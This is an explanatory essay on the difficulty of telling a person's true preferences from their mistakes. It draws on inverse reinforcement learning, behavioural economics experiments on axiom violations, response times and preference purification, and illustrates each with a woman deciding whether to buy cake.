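| Maximum entropy | The full ranking of policies | A wrong amount of randomness | No simple description |

A wrong β is harmless because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number. Even if the woman takes more care over some choices than others, the best action in each situation will still be ranked highest. This fails when her most common choice is a mistake, as buying cake would be if she wants to stop buying it.

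None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the consequences of actions. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call the result for the discount factor somewhat surprising, since researchers often choose it fairly arbitrarily. Their later work measures how far the inferred reward function is from the true one, on a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, for a reward function and its exact reverse. Even a tiny error in the discount factor means this distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

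The reason is that potential shaping cancels out only if the analyst assumes the woman's real discount factor. If the analyst assumes 0.90 and the real factor is 0.89, a situation with a potential of 1,000 leaves a difference of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, far more than the 0.85 she gets from cake. As with the surprise bag, the worst case requires extreme rewards. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a rough model of a bias usually did better than the Boltzmann model, which suggests that ordinary errors may do less harm.

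Small errors in the observed choices can also reverse the inferred preference. If the woman buys cake on 501 visits out of 1,000, the Boltzmann model implies that she slightly prefers it, and with 499 it implies the opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour can avoid such reversals. Their proof concerns people who hardly care which policy they follow, and they consider such people unlikely. In the bakery, the mistake would also do little harm to a woman who is nearly indifferent.

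### People who discount hyperbolically

The three standard models assume exponential discounting, in which each additional unit of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. This is the only kind of discounting under which a person's plans never change merely because time has passed. Human choices seem closer to hyperbolic discounting.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30. With discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home. A naive person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees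 this and never joins. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for noisy versions of all three, behaviour doesn't pin down the rewards well enough to show what the person should do under exponential discounting, except at one particular discount rate. This holds in nearly every environment, even if the analyst knows exactly how the person discounts.

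In the earlier example of temptation, the woman got 6 from cake this evening and −10 from discomfort tomorrow, which made cake worth 1 at the counter. She would behave the same way there if cake gave her 1 and no discomfort. Evans and colleagues judged choices by their undiscounted totals, so buying cake is a mistake in the first case, where the total is −4, but sensible in the second, where it is 1. An analyst could therefore have the right theory of her bias and still not know whether her purchases were mistakes.

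Offering her the chance to rule out cake a day in advance might help. At that point, cake is worth about −0.3 to her with the discomfort, and 0.5 without it. But her answer separates the two cases only if committing herself has no drawback or appeal of its own.

### Limited attention and types of people

Patterns across a population can also have more than one explanation. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, compares two models of people deciding whether to buy a product. In the standard model, people consider everything but have different tastes. In the other, everyone has the same tastes, but each person ignores any product above a certain price. Patel proves that the attention model can reproduce any pattern of purchases that the standard model can produce under the common assumption that income doesn't affect whether people buy.

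In one of Patel's examples, two-thirds of people buy the product at $1, one-third at $2, and nobody at $3, so one-third of the population stops buying when the price rises from $1 to $2. The standard model assumes that tastes differ, so those people valued the product at between $1 and $2, and each loses less than $1. The attention model assumes that they stopped because they no longer noticed the product. It was still worth at least $3 to them, so each loses at least $2. Including the people who keep buying and pay $1 more, the average loss across the population is $0.50 in the standard model and at least $1 in the attention model. A government deciding whether to tax the product would want to know which figure to use.

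The models can sometimes be distinguished, because a sudden drop in sales at a particular price would fit the attention model but not the standard one. Patel also shows how to calculate the losses exactly if the attention model is right and some people notice the product at every price, because the highest price those people will pay reveals what the product is worth to everyone. Patel concedes that judging one person's loss by other people's choices is philosophically unappealing.

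An analyst who already knows what kinds of people there are can sometimes work out how common each kind is. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, consider an analyst who sees only the total share of people choosing each option. Imagine three types of customer at the bakery. One type always buys cake, another buys cake or a roll with equal probability, and another is equally likely to buy cake, a roll or nothing. If 60% of customers buy cake, 25% buy a roll and 15% buy nothing, the analyst can calculate the mix:

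- Only customers who are equally likely to do any of the three ever buy nothing, and they do so a third of the time, so they make up 45% of the total.
- These customers account for 15 of the 25 percentage points of rolls. Those who choose between cake and a roll account for the other 10, and so make up 20%.
- The remaining 35% always buy cake.

Kops and colleagues prove that this works, for almost all values of the probabilities, exactly when the analyst can pair each type with a different option that it sometimes chooses. The types may differ in their mistakes as well as their tastes. In another of their examples, everyone ranks the options the same way, but some people can consider only a few at a time. People who consider everything always choose the best option, people who overlook one choose the best or the second best, and so on. The analyst can therefore pair each type with a different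 option.

Whether such a pairing exists depends only on which options each type might choose, but the calculation also requires the probability of each choice. If customers who might buy either cake or a roll took the roll only 20% of the time, the same sales would mean that they made up 50% of all customers and that only 5% always bought cake. Kops and colleagues show that, under stronger conditions, observing choices on several occasions can reveal both the probabilities and the mix of types.

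"Almost all" excludes cases where two types behave identically. People who want cake but fail to buy it on 3 evenings out of 10 buy it as often as people who want to stop but lapse on 7. The bakery's sales would be the same whatever the mix of these two types among its customers.

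## Evidence beyond choices that can mark a choice as a mistake

An analyst needs evidence other than sales to tell these two types of customer apart. Linguists count a sentence as an error if the speaker takes it back, or stops producing such sentences when they have more time or less to remember. Economists have tried similar tests on choices and have also timed people's decisions. AI researchers have asked whether looking inside the brain would help.

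### Taking a choice back

Over lunch at a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some imaginary gambles. Savage was there to present a theory of rational choice, and his answers broke one of its axioms, the basic rules that choices must follow to count as consistent. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how he came to see one of those answers as an error. Savage pictured the gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets:

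| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But tickets 12–100 pay the same under gambles 1 and 2, and the same under gambles 3 and 4, so they give no reason to prefer one gamble in either pair. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 the same as gamble 4. Anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should therefore prefer 3 to 4. Savage switched to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

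Savage could see from the broken axiom that his answers conflicted, but not which one to change. He could equally have kept gamble 4 and switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about someone who picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. If this person has consistent preferences, at least one choice was wrong, but the pattern doesn't show which. Savage decided which answer to change by thinking about the eleven tickets. Dietrich and colleagues find his reasoning coherent, but deny that it shows researchers can identify other people's errors.

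Other people were harder to persuade. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people similar problems, showed them arguments against their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds, though the gambles were imaginary and the group was small. In a recent experiment with 147 people and real payments, many changed their answers after reading the arguments, but about as many switched to breaking the axiom as switched to following it, so violations were about as common afterwards as before.

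Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before confronting them with their choices. They define a mistake as a violation that the person would not maintain after fully understanding the axiom and their own choices. Their experiment had 110 participants, mostly students, who played for real money:

1. Participants saw each rule as a diagram with coloured circles for lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves.
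2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to show people breaking these rules.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

About 85% of participants endorsed each of the six axioms. To check that people weren't accepting whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only 11% accepted these. People who endorsed an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't endorse it, a difference that could be due to chance.

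The table shows what people did about the conflicts for four of the axioms and for all six together. In the few remaining cases, they made some other combination of changes.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking away an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
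| Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't change your choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistaken choices. When people resolved a conflict with an axiom, they changed their choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for conflicts with the opposite rules.

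The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Tiredness may explain some of them, since in a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, the share left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to revise to 65% at the last. Some people may also have wanted to follow an axiom in general but make an exception in a particular case.

### How the question affects the answer

Two papers from 2026 suggest that Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion was too broad. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. For only two of the six axioms (the first two rows of the table), they found clear evidence that people corrected violations of the axiom more often than violations of its opposite. They then tested just the axiom about taking away an option in a new online experiment with 451 people. Participants corrected 21% of their violations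 of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite. In the original laboratory experiment, participants had corrected about 71% of their violations of the axiom by the same measure.

The online data may be poor, since 51% of participants endorsed the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory. Many online participants may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

Bayle and colleagues give two explanations for why people rarely corrected violations of the axiom about mixing lotteries, which is closely related to the one Savage broke. People may reject the axiom, in which case their choices are not mistakes by their own standards. Or the axiom may be so complicated that they can't see how their choices conflict with it, and those choices may be mistakes that the test failed to detect.

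Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought the original experiment was biased towards the axioms. It showed them beside absurd rules, which could make them look better than they are, and it gave participants no hint of why anyone might want to break one. The version they ran with 237 participants in Bonn left out the absurd rules and showed what both lotteries would pay on the same draw. In one problem, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of €30, but one offered a 42% chance of €9 and the other only 38%. The 42% lottery is at least as likely to beat any given amount, so one of the axioms favours it. However, on one draw in five it would pay nothing while the other paid €30, and someone who expected to regret this might break the axiom on purpose.

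Herweg and colleagues also let everyone revise, including those who had never endorsed the axiom. They called a violation intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and didn't endorse it at the end, and a mistake if the person endorsed it and revised their choices to satisfy it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional.

This figure doesn't directly contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because they offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the axiom. But the two experiments also gave people different things to think about, since one put an axiom next to the choices that broke it and the other made the possible regret easy to see. Treating the revised choice as correct assumes that people revised it under the right conditions.

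People who think more carefully were not more likely to side with the axiom either. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the axiom about mixing lotteries on another 500 people online, who also took the Cognitive Reflection Test and similar puzzles. Among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it, compared with 27% and 30% of people with above-average scores. If, as Slovic and Tversky suggested, an axiom gains support when people accept it more readily the better they understand it, these results do not support this one.

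### Making the decision easier

If someone chooses badly because a decision is complicated, simplifying it should change their choice. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi (2022) develop this idea into a measure of financial mistakes. They describe the same future payment in two ways, one of which requires the person to understand compound interest.

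For example, $10 invested at 1% a day grows to about $20.47 in 72 days. Someone who understands this should value the investment exactly as much as a promise of $20.47 in 72 days. If they would give up $15 today for the promise but only $11 for the investment, the $4 gap measures how badly they misunderstand the investment. A very impatient person might give up only $5 for either and would show no gap, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how patient people ought to be.

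Ambuehl and colleagues used this measure to evaluate two short courses on compound interest. Both courses improved participants' scores on a test of financial knowledge and changed their choices in the expected direction, but only one reduced the average size of their mistakes. This can happen because a course that makes everyone value investments more helps people who undervalued them but harms those who already overvalued them.

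The method assumes that the two descriptions are equivalent in every way the person cares about, and that the person understands the simple one. These assumptions are modest for a sum of money on a fixed date. The woman who buys cake is a harder case. If she underestimates how much sugar is in it, a clear label would reveal the same kind of mistake. But if she knows exactly what she is eating and finds it hard to resist, no simpler description of the cake would show whether she really wants it.

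### How long a decision takes

People tend to decide quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when the options seem close. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that response times can sometimes reveal a preference that cannot be inferred from the choices alone.

Let v be how much better cake seems to the woman, on a particular evening, than abstaining. It is the true difference in value plus a passing error that averages zero. She buys cake if v is positive, and she decides faster the further v is from zero. So she buys within, say, two seconds when v exceeds some number c, and refuses within two seconds when v is below −c. A longer time limit corresponds to a smaller c.

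The average of v can be written as

E[v] = ∫ [P(v > c) − P(v < −c)] dc,

where c runs from zero upwards. If her purchases outnumber her refusals within every time limit, the expression in brackets is never negative, and the average of v must be positive. Because the errors average zero, cake is then truly worth more to her.

Suppose that over 100 evenings she buys cake on 70 and refuses it on 30. She buys it within two seconds on 15 evenings and refuses it that fast on 5, and within five seconds the counts are 40 and 15. If purchases also outnumber refusals at every other time limit, she prefers cake. But if she refused within two seconds on 20 evenings and bought that fast on only 5, refusals would outnumber purchases at two seconds but not overall, and the analyst could not tell which she prefers without knowing exactly how speed depends on v.

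Response times would protect an analyst from an error that the Boltzmann model leads to. In the earlier example of passing cravings, the woman values abstaining 1 unit more than cake but still buys cake on 7 evenings out of 10. Cake seems better by only 1 unit on those evenings and worse by about 5.7 on the other 3, so she would buy slowly and refuse quickly. An analyst who timed her choices would have no grounds for concluding that she prefers cake.

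The method does not help with a steady temptation. If the smell of the bakery makes cake seem 2 units better every evening, the errors no longer average zero, and the response times could indicate a preference for cake even if she wants to stop buying it. A habit might also make her buy quickly for reasons unrelated to value.

Speed is ambiguous in real data too. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who changed their choices to fit the axiom first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. The faster group may have had stronger preferences, or the slower group may have been confused. Those who changed neither took 27 seconds, and it seems unlikely that they all felt strongly about doing nothing.

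In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Ayush Sawarni, Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar and Vasilis Syrgkanis (2025) add raters' response times to the comparisons that developers use to train reward models for AI systems. They assume that a rater gathers evidence about two responses until it favours one strongly enough. Under the standard version of this model, making a preference one and a half times as strong might raise the share of raters who choose the better response from 99% to 99.9%. That change is hard to detect, but the average decision time would fall by about a third. They prove that, for simple reward functions, response times can greatly reduce the error in the learned rewards when preferences are strong.

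Response times help to measure how strongly raters lean towards a response, but not whether they are right to. A rater who always picks the longer response out of habit would be fast and consistent, and the reward model would learn that length is very valuable. Raters also slow down when a response is long or someone interrupts them, so developers would have to separate these delays from real hesitation.

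### Looking inside the chooser

A complete model of the woman's brain would contain far more information than her behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems do not directly cover such a model, because they compare explanations of behaviour alone. Even with brain data, an AI system would probably need people to label some examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, as Stuart Armstrong (2020) explains in *Learning human preferences*.

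He describes an optimistic scenario and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough. Programmers might tell the system that a certain case of anchoring is a bias, and that people are at least slightly rational. The system could then learn much more from psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias. Without those labels, it would treat a psychology paper about bias as more behaviour to predict rather than as claims to believe, much as listeners treat a dishonest politician's speech.

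In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias has nearly the same form as a taste, and is more like many preferences than like hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its parts. For instance, some moral views about purity draw on disgust. A system might then sort all the labelled examples correctly and still go wrong on new ones, because its category of "preferences" mixed preferences with biases. More intelligence wouldn't solve this, just as even an ideally intelligent program will misclassify pictures if its training labels are wrong.

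A reader, Steven Byrnes, asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would also want a way to translate the brain's state into beliefs, preferences and biases. In a follow-up post, Armstrong distinguished seeing how a system works inside from knowing which role each part plays. The researchers who found 172 chess concepts inside Maia-2 could check their classifiers because the rules of chess determine whether a piece is under threat, but nobody has a similar way to check a claim about what the woman values.

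People interpret one another without such a key, so a system might instead find and copy the part of the brain that does this. Armstrong considers this too, but the system would have to distinguish that part from the rest of the brain, which again may need labels.

Brain data could still exclude some explanations. If recordings showed that the woman never noticed the bakery on the 3 evenings she went without cake, it would be hard to argue that she had resisted temptation. Recordings might also show that she weighs the consequences of each option, which would be evidence against the idea that she acts from a fixed habit and values nothing.

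Another reader of the post, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same beliefs and preferences lie behind both, any difference must come from bias. The woman approves of going without cake but buys it anyway, so at least one of these responses would be biased. Martin expects approval to be less biased than action, partly because people discount the future less when they say what they prefer than when they act. Approval may often be less biased, but people also say they approve of things because others expect them to.

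### Discarding suspect choices

Evidence about how someone made a choice can also justify ignoring that choice. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) built a method around this idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. As Patel explains, their basic rule ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The rule involves no claim about what goes on in the person's mind. It often leaves options unranked, as it does for the woman, who sometimes buys cake and sometimes doesn't.

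An analyst can drop the choices people made under conditions that interfere with understanding, and apply the rule to the rest. Patel describes a sales tax experiment by Raj Chetty and colleagues that uses this approach. American shops usually add the tax at the till. When the researchers put the full price on the shelf, demand fell by about 8%, so many customers had apparently been overlooking the tax. The researchers assumed that people chose correctly when they could see the full price, and used those choices to judge the others.

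Patel notes that the basic rule can also give the wrong answer if people overlook some of their options. Perhaps the bakery keeps a fruit tart behind the cakes, and the woman would love it but has never noticed it. She never chooses the tart when cake is available and sometimes buys cake when the tart is there, so the rule ranks cake above the tart. An analyst would have to know what she had noticed before deciding which evenings to discard.

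Craving is harder to classify than a hidden tart or a hidden tax. In an earlier paper, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) argued that signals associated with a drug can disrupt the brain's forecast of how much pleasure the drug will bring, so that an addict takes it by mistake. If the smell of the bakery disrupted the woman's forecast in the same way, an analyst could discard her purchases and keep her advance orders. But the smell may only make her hungry and leave her forecast accurate. Her purchases would then involve no misunderstanding, and the analyst would have no reason under this approach to discard them.

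### Whether there is a true preference to find

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) use the term "preference purification" for the wider project of recovering a person's true preferences by removing the effects of error. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, they object that this project treats people as if each had a perfectly rational agent inside them, with consistent preferences that faulty psychology distorts before the person acts. They find no psychological evidence for such an agent.

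Their main example comes from *Nudge*, in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria where the position of the food affects what people take. A customer might take cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front. Thaler and Sunstein define bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. But a customer with all these advantages might still find whichever food was in front more appealing. They would know exactly what was in the cake and how the display affected them, but this knowledge would not imply that they should want the fruit.

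The objection is strongest when the options differ only in appeal. It has little force against Ambuehl and colleagues, whose participants could value $20.47 and went wrong only in calculating what the investment would pay. Complete self-control is a more doubtful condition, because to say that the woman lacks self-control when she buys cake, we must already have decided that her plan to stop represents her better than her appetite does.

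Dietrich and colleagues add that a policy for the whole population needs a standard of error that almost everyone accepts. Most people would accept that overlooking a tax is an error, but it is less clear that they would say the same about eating whichever dessert looks nicest.

Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can purify preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. They may think that a well-informed and attentive choice is a better guide to what is good for someone than a careless one. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it turns the purified preference into an estimate of what would benefit the person. The analyst then needs some view about why attentive choices are better for people.

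A more radical objection is that people may have no settled preferences until they have to choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and proposes that AI systems learn the concepts people use to evaluate their options. The woman may consistently judge that cake is delicious, bad for her, and comforting after a hard day. If she weighs these judgments afresh each evening, she may have no stored preference about cake for her purchases to conflict with.

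She could still make mistakes on this view. She might believe that a cake contains no sugar when it does, or forget to consider her health and later wish she had. An analyst could look for these mistakes in what goes into her preference without assuming that she already has a finished ranking in her head. The difficulty comes back when the analyst asks how much weight her health should have had, because the evidence for that weight is her choices and statements, which may contain mistakes too.

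Some of the experiments behind the claim that people construct their preferences may show only that people answer noisily, as O'Donoghue and colleagues found when they reanalysed comparisons between gambles and fixed sums. Even a constructed preference can set a standard for later choices. A person may have had no view about learning the piano until a friend suggested it, but once they have decided to learn, they can count not practising as a failure. Savage, too, may have had no settled preference between gambles 3 and 4 before that lunch.

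### Which readings of the woman's evenings the tests could exclude

The woman may want cake and sometimes skip it by mistake, want to stop eating it and often lapse, or want different things on different evenings. The table lists a possible result from each test and the interpretation that result would count against.

| Test | Possible result | Reading it counts against | What the analyst must assume |
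|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her each morning about the evening before | She regrets every purchase and no abstention | She wants cake, or her wants change | The morning's judgment is the right one for the evening |
| Ask her each morning about the evening before | She stands by every choice | She has steady wants and makes mistakes | She would admit to a mistake |
| Remind her about the bakery as she leaves work | She buys cake on 10 evenings out of 10 | She wants to stop | The reminder jogs her memory without tempting her |
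| Time her decisions at the counter | Purchases lead at every time limit | She wants to stop but has passing cravings | Her errors average zero |
| Record her brain activity | She never notices the bakery on evenings without cake | She wants to stop and resists on those evenings | The analyst can tell what she notices |
| Discard choices she misunderstood | She never buys cake once she knows how much sugar it contains | She wants cake | The label informs her without shaming her |

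Several tests together could make one reading much more likely than the others. If the woman bought cake every evening that she got a reminder, still approved of her choice each morning, and had never noticed the bakery on the evenings she went without cake, few people would still think she wanted to stop.

The tests are least reliable in cases of temptation. Someone who wants to stop eating cake but gives in might buy it quickly, understand exactly what is in it, and regret it in the morning. Someone who wants cake but has learned to feel guilty about it might do the same. Asking the buyer whether they would still regret the cake if nobody disapproved might distinguish the two cases, provided they know the answer.
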